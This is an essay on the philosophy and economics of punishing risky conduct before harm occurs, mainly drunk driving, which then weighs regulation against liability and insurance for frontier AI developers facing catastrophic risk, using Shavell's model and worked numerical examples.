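Lewis's own explanation is that the law is running a lottery in disguise. Suppose that a court punished attempted killers by exposing them to the same risk that they had imposed. An attacker who gave the victim an 80% chance of dying would draw from a bundle of eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean execution. Officials could hold the draw before the trial without making it any less fair. They could also replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, and execute the attacker if the stand-in victim died.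 But the most exact re-enactment available is the crime itself. A law that executes the attacker if the victim dies, and otherwise imposes a short sentence, is therefore the same lottery without the straws. (Lewis says that the argument works almost as well with some other maximum penalty.)

Lewis was writing about people who try to kill, but his idea of punishment as a lottery extends to drunk drivers, thousands of whom kill nobody for every one who does. Every drunk driver who is caught faces a fine and a ban, and the very few who kill someone face prison as well. On this view, the fine and the ban are punishment for imposing the risk, so a driver who hurt nobody deserves them as much as one who killed someone. English law doesn't fit the lottery exactly, because a drunk driver who kills someone isn't guilty of the more serious offence if their driving was otherwise faultless.

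Whether such a lottery is just is a separate question. A defender can point out that people accept lotteries as equal treatment when they have to assign a burden that can't be divided. An opponent can reply that some of the equally guilty die while others go free. Lewis thinks the defender is winning the argument but that justice is on the opponent's side, and he admits he doesn't understand why. This is a problem for punishing offenders so differently depending on whether they caused harm, but it gives no reason to let those who caused none go unpunished.

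### What a death adds

In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff defends the view that the results of a crime should affect its punishment. He begins by separating attacks from endangerments. An attacker intends harm, so an attack that harms nobody has failed, and we can ask whether the attacker deserves a lighter punishment as a result. A drunk driver doesn't intend harm, so getting home without hurting anyone isn't a failure. The driver's basic wrong is creating the danger, and the question is how much a death should add to the punishment.

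Duff thinks that causing a death should add to a driver's punishment, because killing someone is worse than endangering them, but that it should add only a little. Duff treats punishment as a way to communicate blame, and a driver who never meant to hurt anyone doesn't need a change of heart to be horrified by a death. Duff thinks a court should assume that the driver is horrified, much as it presumes innocence, so it doesn't need a long sentence to convey the blame. Duff would keep this presumption even for a driver who plainly doesn't care, because courts should punish people for what they did and not for their feelings afterwards.

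When Duff wrote, driving under the influence carried up to six months in prison, and causing death by careless driving while under the influence carried up to fourteen years. Duff considered such an increase unjustified. The maximum for the fatal offence has since risen to life. In *Drunk Driving*, Steinbock (1985) argues nearly the opposite, that a significant class of drunk drivers who kill are guilty of murder and often go unpunished for it.

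The argument for punishing a driver more when someone dies is stronger than Duff's argument that the increase should be modest. If a death makes the wrong much worse, the sentence could be much heavier, however sorry the driver is. But this dispute is only about drivers who kill someone. Duff has no doubt that a driver who endangers others and hurts nobody has done wrong and deserves a punishment that fits the danger.

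### From harm to risk

Liberal writers usually use the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859), to set limits on the criminal law. Under this principle, society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, so it can't ban conduct merely because most people dislike it. Joel Feinberg developed the principle for criminal law in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he defined a harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. Losing a fair race isn't a harm in this sense, because it sets back the runner's interests without wronging them.

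A principle that covered only completed harms would protect people too late, so Feinberg extended it to risks. The more serious the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the law may step in. A legislature should weigh the size of the risk, which combines the harm's seriousness and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person doing it and to everyone else. An ambulance driver on the way to a heart attack may reasonably go through a red light, but a commuter who is late for work may not, even if the junction is equally busy.

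Whether it is fair to punish someone for taking a risk depends heavily on what the risky conduct achieves. A driver at 0.08 is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one, so driving ten miles drunk carries about the same risk of a crash as driving forty miles sober. No legislature would jail somebody for driving forty miles sober. But the sober driver gets forty miles of travel in return for the risk, while most of the drunk driver's risk only saves a taxi fare.

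Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974, chapter 4) that people have rights nobody may violate without their consent. He then asked how small a chance of violating a right is itself a violation. If any chance counts, the law may forbid driving, lighting a fire or carrying a ladder down the street. But if no chance counts, someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger has done nothing wrong as long as the gun doesn't fire. Nozick could not see how a theory of natural rights would draw a principled line between the risks that count as violations and those that don't.

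A society could permit risky acts and make people pay for the injuries they cause. Nozick objected that people would still fear some injuries even if they were sure of compensation, and that those who were frightened but never hurt would receive nothing. He concluded that a society may forbid some risky acts but should compensate people whom the ban puts at a real disadvantage. His example was a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive but might never have hurt anyone. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette is owed nothing. A driver who chose to drink and has to wait for the alcohol to wear off has a much weaker claim to compensation than the person with epilepsy.

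The legal philosophers Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, start from public decisions instead of individual rights. A society that allows driving has to decide together which risks are worth accepting for its benefits, and conduct counts as dangerous only if its risk is normally unreasonable. This answers the dilemma. Sober drivers expose one another to similar risks, and even people who never drive depend on deliveries and ambulances, but a drunk driver exposes everyone to an extra risk that brings them no benefit. The standard is imprecise, however, because people will disagree about how much extra risk is unreasonable. Somebody has to settle that before a driver can know what the law requires.

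### Kinds of endangerment offence

In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), Duff defines endangering people as creating a significant risk that they will suffer harm. A risk is significant if it gives someone a reason to act differently or take precautions. People who culpably endanger others are at fault for indifference, which means not caring about other people's safety as much as they should, even if they aren't hostile to anyone. English law has no general offence of endangerment, only specific ones such as dangerous driving.

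Legislatures can write these offences in several ways, and the wording determines which drivers who hurt nobody are guilty. German lawyers distinguish concrete endangerment, which requires that the conduct put a particular person or thing at risk, from abstract endangerment, which doesn't. Someone who drives round a blind bend on the wrong side of the road concretely endangers a driver coming the other way. If nobody is coming, the endangerment is abstract, since no one is in danger but the driver takes the risk without knowing that. Duff and Marshall point out that lawyers also use "abstract endangerment" for offences that ban a type of conduct because it is usually dangerous. They think the shared label makes it harder to see the real problem with these offences, which is that some people who commit them endanger nobody and take no unreasonable risk.

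| What the offence requires | Example | Is a drunk driver on an empty road guilty? | Is a driver whom the drink hasn't affected guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual danger to a person or valuable property | Section 315c of the German Criminal Code: driving while unfit through drink and thereby endangering someone | No | No |
| Dangerous conduct, whether or not anyone is in its path | Section 4 of the Road Traffic Act 1988: driving while unfit through drink | Yes | No |
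| A type of conduct that is usually dangerous | Section 5 of the same Act: driving over the limit | Yes | Yes |

Germany also punishes drivers who are unfit through drink even if they endanger nobody. The maximum sentence is one year, or five if they endanger someone.

If an offence requires actual danger, punishment again depends on luck, because whether another car was coming is as much a matter of chance as whether the two collided. Such an offence also differs less from the others than it seems to. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a car is coming round the bend, and a one in two chance of hitting it if so. Before the driver turns, the chance of a collision is one in ten. Learning that a car is there raises the chance to one in two, but the driver had to decide whether to turn without knowing that.

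The probability of a collision depends on what the person estimating it knows. Someone who knew everything about the road would have put it at zero on the empty bend. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that understanding risk as probability cannot account for most offences that are explicitly about creating risk. A measured limit lets courts avoid this difficulty, but it also punishes any driver over it for whom the conduct isn't risky.

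### The driver at 0.081

Suppose an experienced driver leaves a restaurant with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.081% and drives home without making a mistake. In California this is a crime. English prosecutors allow a small margin above the limit on a breath test, but a driver just above that margin could still complain that prosecution is unfair.

One good drive is weak evidence that the driver was safe. Drunk drivers nearly always get home without a crash, so we would expect an uneventful trip even from an impaired driver. Such a trip doesn't show how the driver would have reacted if a child had run into the road.

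Duff and Marshall focus on what the driver knows. Many people at this level are impaired, so they are dangerous even if they hurt nobody. Others are unimpaired but can't be sure of it, so they are taking a chance with other people's safety, like the driver on the blind bend. A few may know that this much alcohol doesn't affect their driving, perhaps because they have taken tests. Only these drivers have a real grievance, because they neither create an unreasonable risk nor take a chance on creating one.

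Duff and Marshall split the harm principle in two to decide whether the law may punish drivers who hurt nobody. The Harmful Conduct Principle allows the state to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes or risks harm. It doesn't cover a driver who knows that the drink has had no effect. The wider Harm Prevention Principle allows the state to regulate conduct whenever doing so efficiently prevents harm. An alcohol limit without exceptions may well prevent more harm than a law against proven impairment. If it does, the principle supports applying the limit to everyone, including drivers who would have been safe without it.

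If the law exempted drivers who know that they can drive safely, the overconfident would be the most likely to rely on the exemption. Drivers tend to overrate their own skill, and after three drinks they are poorly placed to reassess it. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, objects that arguments of this kind stress how badly individuals judge their own risks but assume, without saying so, that the body they must defer to judges better. That body is usually a legislature, which can also judge badly. The objection is stronger against Fissell's example of underage possession of alcohol, where a young person may be mature and may never open the bottle. Legislatures that chose a BAC limit at least had crash studies to go on.

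An official test would avoid relying on drivers to judge themselves. Those who performed well enough after several drinks could receive a licence to exceed the normal limit. Duff and Marshall consider such a scheme and ask who would pay for it. If the state paid, everyone would subsidise a few people's freedom to drink and drive. If the drivers paid, the rich could buy their way out of a rule that still bound the poor. Exemptions would also remove any benefit that comes from drivers seeing everyone else obey the same rule. And a safe driver who never took the test would still be breaking the law, so the original complaint would still apply to that driver.

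Without a fixed limit, prosecutors also have to prove in each trial that alcohol affected that particular driver, as they did in California before 1981. But making convictions easier is a dangerous reason to expand the criminal law, because the same reason would justify abolishing defence lawyers. Duff and Marshall themselves say that easing the prosecutor's burden isn't a good enough reason to drop the requirement of fault. They give convenience more weight in designing regulations, which don't condemn anyone on their own.

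Their argument for punishing the safe driver has two steps. First, the limit is a justified regulation if it prevents harm efficiently and doesn't burden people unreasonably. Arranging a lift home is a small burden, even for someone who could have driven safely. Second, citizens have a duty to obey justified regulations that protect everyone, so breaking one is wrong even when it endangers nobody. Proving that the driving was safe is therefore no defence for the driver at 0.081, who is charged with breaking a rule that others needed everyone to keep, not with driving dangerously.

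This is the most convincing answer to the safe driver, but it has consequences that supporters of strict limits may not like. If the offence is only disobedience, courts shouldn't sentence the driver as impaired unless the prosecution has proved impairment. Disobedience may also seem too slight a wrong for a criminal record. Germany, for instance, treats driving at 0.05 as a regulatory offence, with a fine and a short ban. Duff and Marshall accept that a regulatory offence may sometimes be better, since they claim only that there is a good reason to use the criminal law, and other reasons may outweigh it.

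The duty to obey a limit also depends on whether the limit works. Scotland's lower limit may have prevented no accidents, since the studies of it don't rule that out. If so, a safe driver at 0.06 in Glasgow could fairly say that the rule imposed a burden without protecting anyone. Better enforcement might make the same limit effective, which would also strengthen the moral case for obeying it.

### Husak's objections

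In *Is Drunk Driving a Serious Offense?* (1994), Douglas Husak doubts that ordinary drunk driving is as serious an offence as its reputation suggests. He separates the seriousness of a social problem from the seriousness of each act that contributes to it. Drunk driving kills many people because many people do it, but an offender is punished for one trip, and the chance that any one trip will kill somebody is very small.

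A defender of the current law can reply that even a small chance of killing a stranger is serious when the driver takes it only to save a taxi fare, and that the driver's indifference matters even when the risk is small. This is a good argument against abolishing the offence, but a weaker one for severe penalties just above the limit, because people show the same indifference when they drive while exhausted or glance at a phone. Husak's point supports lighter penalties near the limit and heavier ones for the very drunk, who pose a much greater risk.

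Husak's *Overcriminalization* (2007) proposes general limits on the criminal law. According to Duff and Marshall, one of them is that more than half of those who commit an offence of this type must cause harm or create an unjustified risk. Sweden's blood alcohol limit of 0.02 would have trouble meeting this requirement, because the Virginia Beach study found no increase in crashes at that level.

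It is harder to tell whether most drivers at 0.08 are dangerous. Their average crash risk is four times that of a sober driver, but the average would also be four if 40% of them were 8.5 times as likely to crash as when sober and the other 60% were unaffected. Researchers would need to test individual drivers to find out. But Duff and Marshall think a legislature may reasonably set a limit at which most drivers are still fit to drive, if the possible harm is grave and the restriction slight.

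Husak also holds that a criminal law should reach no further than it must to achieve its purpose. A law that covers safe drivers seems to violate this principle, but Husak accepts that the state can't always exempt them. The result, Husak writes, "should be tolerated reluctantly—even if it is a practical necessity". Duff and Marshall reply that there is less to regret than Husak thinks, because a safe driver who breaks a justified rule has still done something wrong. They also mention a bleaker position, that convicting this driver is unjust but necessary to prevent deaths.

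Husak's position seems closer to the truth if the public takes a conviction to mean that someone is a dangerous driver. Most people who hear of a drink-driving conviction will assume this, whatever the statute requires the prosecutor to prove. Duff and Marshall's defence works best where the public sees the offence as breaking a safety rule and the penalty is proportionate.

### Harm through someone else's choice

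A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury directly. Other people may contribute indirectly, such as a friend who lends the car or a barman who serves the fifth pint. In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch argue that punishing people like these is justified only if, besides preventing harm, it is fair to hold them responsible for what somebody else later chose to do.

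Suppose someone leaves a gun and ammunition in a parked car, and a thief steals the gun and shoots somebody. On a view that Duff and Marshall describe, the owner may be answerable only if there was "some form of normative involvement" in the shooting, such as leaving the gun there to help the thief. Otherwise, the shooting was the thief's separate decision as a responsible adult. If the law ignored that distinction, almost anyone could be punished for what a stranger did with something they had sold, written or left lying around. By the same reasoning, a friend who hands the keys to someone plainly drunk and urges them to drive is much easier to blame than a barman who doesn't know how the customer is getting home.

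Duff and Marshall argue that citizens owe one another some care not to make crime easy. Leaving a loaded gun where any thief can find it shows disregard for other people's safety, even if the owner hopes nobody will take it. They concede that nobody could say exactly how much care this duty requires. People would have little idea what they were allowed to do under a law that only prohibited making crime too easy, so legislatures write specific rules about who may own a gun and where owners must lock it up.

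Gun licensing raises the same problem as the driver at 0.081. Some people who keep a gun without a licence are as careful as any licensed owner, and know it. Punishing them is fair only if the rules prevent enough harm, and burden careful owners little enough, that everyone has a duty to follow them. This case is harder than drink-driving because the state must justify both punishing people who are safe and holding people responsible for dangers that would arise only through someone else's crime.

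### Where these writers agree

Feinberg, Husak, Simester and von Hirsch, and Duff and Marshall all accept that the law may punish some risky conduct before anyone is hurt, but none thinks that a mere chance of harm is enough. The risk has to be unreasonable, given how likely and how serious the harm is and what the conduct is worth. They also agree that punishment requires wrongdoing, so a government can't justify a criminal offence just by showing that it would reduce accidents. A rule that covers harmless people needs further justification, including evidence that it works and that a narrower rule wouldn't work as well.

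These writers disagree about what kind of wrongdoing justifies punishment. Husak thinks most offenders must have been dangerous themselves, and he regards convicting the rest as regrettable at best. Duff and Marshall think it is enough that the offender broke a rule they had a duty to obey. Simester and von Hirsch require a closer connection than Duff and Marshall do before holding one person responsible for another's choices. Steinbock thinks a death should increase the sentence a great deal, Duff thinks it should increase it a little, and Lewis suspects it shouldn't increase it at all.

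The disagreement affects the penalty for the driver at 0.081 more than the verdict. Husak would reluctantly convict if the state had no workable way to exempt safe drivers, and Duff and Marshall would convict because the driver broke the rule. Neither position justifies sentencing this driver as someone proved dangerous.

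## When does it pay to regulate the risk and not wait for the damage?

In arguing for punishing the safe driver, Duff and Marshall assume that the rule prevents harm efficiently. Economists can check this assumption by adding up what people spend on precautions, the harm that still happens and the cost of running the legal system, then comparing the total under regulation before harm with the total under liability after it.

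### Four determinants

The standard account, by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, uses perfect liability as its benchmark. A company that always had to pay for all the harm it caused would spend another dollar on safety whenever that dollar prevented more than a dollar of expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). Officials wouldn't need to know anything about the business.

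In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things, all of which apply to drivers: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves safety decisions to the people who create the risk, so it works best when they know more than officials do. A driver can see the road and the weather, and no official could write a rule for every bend. But researchers with thousands of breath samples know more than any one driver about how alcohol affects driving. Judging only by who knows more, liability is better for most driving decisions, but a rule is better for alcohol.

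The threat of having to pay damages is weak if the person who causes the harm has little to lose, and few drivers own enough to pay for a death or a lifelong injury. Compulsory insurance compensates the victim, but then the driver doesn't bear the loss. An insurer could correct this by charging drivers more whenever they drank, if it knew when they did. A driving ban or a prison sentence deters even a driver who has no money.

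Liability also fails if victims don't know whom to sue. This is a small problem on the roads, because a crash happens at a known time and place and most drivers stay at the scene.

Waiting for harm usually costs less to administer. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, points out that the costs of liability arise only when somebody is harmed, whereas a regulator has to check people who would never have hurt anyone. With drink-driving, there are thousands of safe trips for every crash. But a breath test costs much less than a lawsuit. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

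So there is a good economic case for leaving most driving mistakes to the courts while setting a limit for alcohol, which is roughly what legislatures have done. Shavell thinks governments are also broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

### AI developers

A developer knows far more than any official about how it trained a model and what its own tests found, which favours liability. On some questions, though, a government may know more, such as how a terrorist group would use the model. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a regulator who knows something that companies don't about the size of the harm. Companies that underestimate the danger take too little care, even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

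AI developers may also be harder to sue than drivers. The victim of a computer break-in may never learn that an AI model helped write the malicious code, let alone which model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

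Courts can make up for some of this by raising damages. If injurers pay for only one in four of the harms they cause, a court can charge four times the harm in each case it hears, so that the expected payment equals the harm. This only works if the injurer can afford the larger sum.

Regulating AI has one advantage over regulating driving in administrative cost. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could inspect every one of them, while the police test only a small fraction of drivers. But inspecting a frontier model requires scarce experts, and there is no equivalent of a breathalyser test.

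By the four determinants, liability suits some AI harms better than others. It suits the case of a chatbot that gives a customer bad tax advice, because the loss is modest and falls on a known person, who can sue a company with plenty of money. It suits a catastrophe much less well, mainly because of the second determinant.

### When the company can't pay

Someone who can't pay for the harm they cause is judgment-proof, because a court's judgment against them is worth little. Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

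Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a $400 billion catastrophe. (Both dollar figures come from an online discussion of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI bill. The other numbers are illustrative.) The expected harm is $400 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its $5 billion, so its expected liability is at most $5 million a year. If a precaution costing $50 million a year would remove the risk, the benefit to society would be eight times the cost, but the company would spend $50 million to save at most $5 million.

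In Shavell's model, society wants to minimise

x + p(x)h

and the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, h is the harm, q is the chance that victims sue, and y is the company's assets. The expressions match only if the company is certain to be sued and has enough assets to cover the harm. In the example, min(h, y) is $5 billion, so the company behaves as if the harm were one-eightieth of its real size. If victims sue only half the time, its expected liability falls to $2.5 million.

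Now suppose the worst accident would cost $1 billion. The company can pay that, so its expected liability at the same probability is $1 million, equal to the expected harm. It still won't buy the $50 million precaution, but in this case it is right not to. If the probability were 1 in 10, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the company would buy the precaution without a regulator telling it to.

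For the $400 billion catastrophe, a legislature could require the precaution and send inspectors. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a company that omits it, any fine above $100 million makes the expected fine larger than the $50 million cost of complying. The company can pay this because the fine only has to be large enough to make the precaution worth buying, however large the catastrophe would be. It could also pay a tax of $400 million, the expected harm for one year, though it could never pay $400 billion.

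The example depends on the company being fairly small. A developer worth more than $50 billion would buy the precaution to protect itself, and the parent companies of some AI laboratories are worth trillions. But a company's market value isn't cash, and much of it would probably disappear after a catastrophe. Even a developer worth $500 billion is judgment-proof against a $5 trillion harm, and no company could pay for killing a large part of the population.

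### When the regulator doesn't know enough

Inspectors can make a company take a precaution, but the regulator has to choose the right one. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows only the average danger that companies pose, not the danger from each company, so it has to set the same standard for all of them.

For example, suppose that a company spending x million dollars on safety has a 1 in x chance of an accident. An accident would do $100 million of harm at one company and $4.9 billion at another. To minimize the combined cost of precautions and expected harm, the first should spend $10 million and the second $70 million. The total cost for both companies is then $160 million.

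A regulator who knows only that the average harm is $2.5 billion would make both companies spend $50 million. The safer company would spend five times what it should, the more dangerous one would spend too little, and the total would rise to $200 million. Liability would make full use of what each company knows about itself, provided that they can pay. If each is worth only $400 million, the dangerous company spends just $20 million and the total is $285 million. With these numbers, liability does better than the uniform standard if the companies are worth more than about $1.1 billion, and worse if they are worth less.

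Often the best policy is to use both a safety standard and liability for harm. Shavell shows that the standard can then be lower than it would need to be on its own, because the more dangerous companies will do more than it requires for fear of being sued. A driver who is under the alcohol limit, for example, is still liable for harm caused by driving carelessly.

The important exception is when companies can pay for very little of the harm or are very unlikely to be sued. None of them will then do more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing and the standard should be as high as if liability didn't exist. The $5 billion developer is an example because its expected liability is at most a tenth of what the precaution costs. If a legislature sets a light standard for catastrophic risks and expects the courts to do the rest, its poorest developers will still do only what the standard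 requires.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes may take the wrong amount of care. Most accident law uses negligence, which makes an injurer pay only if they took less care than a court considers adequate. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987), an early version of an article published in 1990, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen examine what happens when a company can't tell in advance how much care a court will require.

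Suppose another $1 million of testing would reduce expected harm by $1.5 million, which makes it worth doing. If the company thinks it has an even chance of being found negligent with or without the tests, it expects to save only $750,000 in liability, so it doesn't do them. But if the tests would almost certainly keep it from being found negligent, it could escape its whole liability by doing them, and would pay for them even if they made hardly anyone safer.

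Kolstad and colleagues find that people take too little care when they are very uncertain where courts will draw the line, and too much when they are slightly uncertain. They give car accidents, with which courts have long experience, as an example of slight uncertainty, and a new technology as an example of great uncertainty. In 1987 they had genetic engineering in mind, but AI now fits the description well.

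When a company is uncertain how much care a court will require, a minimum standard fixed in advance helps, because the company knows that no court will accept less. The standard should be lower than the ideal level of care, since the risk of being sued will lead the company to make up the difference. Where companies are already too careful, the same standard makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, found that the argument needs one more assumption, which they call mild.

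How badly the victims are hurt also matters, although neither argument depends on it. Money can't compensate someone who has died the way it can replace a damaged car. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, show that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is partial and potential victims can affect their exposure to the risk, as a pedestrian can by staying at home.

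### Precise rules and general standards

A legislature that acts before harm occurs must also choose how precise to make the law. It can write a rule, such as "Do not drive with a BAC above 0.08", or a standard, such as "Do not drive carelessly". Both apply to drivers who hurt nobody. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

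A rule is expensive to write, because someone has to do the research first, but it is cheap to follow and enforce. Kaplow concludes that rules are better for conduct that happens often and in much the same way each time. A rule that costs $20 million to develop and saves $1,000 in advice and argument each time someone uses it pays for itself after 20,000 uses. An alcohol limit reaches that number very quickly. When conduct is rare or varies a lot, it is cheaper to state a general duty and work out the details only in the cases that arise.

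Frontier AI looks like the second kind. A handful of companies train the most capable models, each generation differs from the last, and the developers can afford good lawyers. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours a general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe over a long list of required tests. But a vague duty brings back the uncertainty that makes companies take too little care. A legislature might therefore add precise rules for the few precautions that everyone agrees on, such as protecting a model from theft.

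### The case for waiting

Waiting gives people time to learn, as legislatures did from decades of crashes before they settled on today's alcohol limits. A government that regulates a technology before any accidents have happened may require precautions that don't help. In the example of the $5 billion developer, the $50 million precaution is worth buying only if it removes at least an eighth of the risk. A regulator with no accidents to study could easily choose a precaution that removes less.

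Rules are also slow to change, and a company that has to pass a particular test has more reason to get better at passing it than to look for a better test. A slow rule matters little for an alcohol limit, because alcohol affects people the same way it did in 1967, but AI models change within months.

A draft of the European Union's AI Act included a requirement that didn't suit the technology. The data used to train certain systems had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued that these criteria conflict with basic statistical ideas in machine learning, and that demanding perfect data could put companies off investing at all. They wanted to rely mainly on liability, so that companies would have to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach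 of the law. After such criticism, legislators softened the requirement before passing the Act, which now asks for data free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

Another drawback of acting early is that it prevents some useful conduct. A ban on models that can find software flaws would also keep them from the engineers who repair those flaws. Nobody sees the repairs those engineers would have made, so officials are likely to give them too little weight.

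Kaminski raises other criticisms of risk regulation in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Regulators tend to assume that people will use a technology and try to fix its faults, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. Risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count. It can make a policy decision look technical, just as the choice of an alcohol limit can seem a matter for scientists alone. It usually doesn't compensate the injured, and the light form now common in AI law lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide.

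These are good objections to relying on risk regulation alone, but they don't all support waiting for the damage. If regulators never consider a ban, the remedy is stricter regulation. The lack of compensation and feedback is a reason to keep liability alongside regulation.

Tran objects that AI systems behave differently in different settings and continue to change, so even a sophisticated list of risks can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people are using a system. Tran concludes that governments should focus more on what happens after harm, including who is responsible and how to compensate the victims.

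This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed list of dangers, but a weaker one against precautions that work without a forecast, such as monitoring a system after release and being able to switch it off. Tran also explains that the features that make AI hard to regulate in advance make it hard to deal with in court, because victims struggle to prove what went wrong and which of several companies caused it. Neither advance regulation nor lawsuits work well when no one can foresee the harm and victims can't trace who caused it.

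The value of waiting depends above all on how severe the first accidents will be. People can learn and recover from small accidents, but if the first serious one is a catastrophe, the lesson comes too late to be useful.

### Making liability stronger

Several proposals try to keep the advantages of liability while making companies bear more of the risk they create. The simplest is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A victim then doesn't have to show what the company should have done differently, which may be impossible for an outsider.

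Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and still has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 million of harm each time it releases a model. The expected harm is $5 million per release, so a release expected to earn $3 million does more harm than good. The developer would go ahead under negligence, because a careful company pays nothing, but not under strict liability, because it would expect to pay more than it earned. Yet strict liability can't make a company pay money it doesn't have, so the $5 billion developer would still face an expected liability of only $5 million.

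Courts can't collect damages from an AI company after a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the company's conduct also risked a harm too large to insure. The reasoning is that a company that would escape paying for the catastrophe should pay extra when it can, just as an injurer who usually isn't caught should pay extra when caught.

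Suppose the carelessness that gives the $5 billion developer a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe also gives it a 1 in 10 chance each year of a $100 million accident. To make the developer bear the full $400 million of expected catastrophic harm, a court would have to add $4 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million, which the company could just about pay. But a total award of $500 million would be enough to make it buy the $50 million precaution, if the precaution prevents both kinds of accident.

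The proposal works only if the smaller accidents come first and fairly often. If they happened once in fifty years, the full addition would be $20 billion, which the company doesn't have. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is what regulators are supposed to be bad at. And American law would have to change, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The $4 billion addition is forty times the $100 million compensation. The smaller addition of $400 million, which is four times the compensation, might survive.

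### Insurance as a regulator

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risk before anything happens. An insurer that covered the whole $400 billion catastrophe would have to charge at least $400 million a year. If the insurer could verify that the company had taken the $50 million precaution, it could remove most of that charge, so the company would take the precaution to save money. A judgment-proof company won't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

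Insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge safer customers less, make customers pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But some insurers have charged too little to win customers, and some have helped policyholders avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

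Trout concludes that insurers have the most to offer where other pressures on a company to be careful are weakest. Customers can avoid a product that often injures them, which gives its maker a reason to make it safer. That pressure is weaker when the harm is a rare disaster that hurts outsiders. The company may also be unable to pay for the damage, its founders may be overconfident, and its rivals may be racing it for customers. Trout finds all of these problems in frontier AI. Research on environmental damage also suggests that companies unable to pay for the harm they cause take more risks, and that requiring them to carry insurance can help.

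For AI, Trout recommends an insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine claims. One specialised insurer would cover the few large developers, which would ideally own it. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the money at risk would still be the developer's own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

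But insurers can run out of money too. If the policy covers only the first $20 billion of a $400 billion catastrophe, a fair premium is about $20 million a year, and a company would rather pay that than spend $50 million on the precaution. The policy would have to cover $50 billion before the saving on premiums matched the cost of the precaution. An insurer could instead refuse to cover any company without the precaution, but it would then be acting much like a licensing authority. Trout also limits the argument to accidents, so it doesn't apply to intentional attacks and misuse, which are a large part of what people fear from AI.

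### A decision test

These arguments come down to a comparison. A rule that applies before harm is worth having if

p × h × e > B + M + C

Here p is the probability of the harm in a year, h is its size, and e is the share of the expected harm that the rule removes beyond what liability would remove. B is what people give up to comply, including the cost of precautions and the benefits of conduct they abandon. M is the loss from mistakes, such as stopping a safe product or giving people false confidence in a dangerous one, and C is the cost of enforcement.

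For drink-driving, B is small because the driver can take a taxi, and C is small because a breath test is quick. The uncertain term is often e. Scotland lowered its alcohol limit without increasing enforcement, and if drivers didn't change their behaviour, e was zero and no estimate of the danger of alcohol could justify the change.

Suppose, more cautiously, that the precaution required by a rule on the $5 billion developer removes only half the risk. The left side is then $200 million a year. If the precaution costs $50 million, delays to useful products $20 million, mistakes $10 million and inspections $10 million, the right side is $90 million and the rule is worth having. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the left side falls to $20 million and the rule is no longer worth having. The two sides are equal when the chance is about 1 in 2,200.

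Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely, and informed people disagree about it by much more than a factor of ten. They may still agree on cheap rules. If a duty to report near misses cost $2 million a year and removed a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth having at any probability above 1 in 10,000.

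## Which other dangerous conditions does the law control before anyone is hurt?

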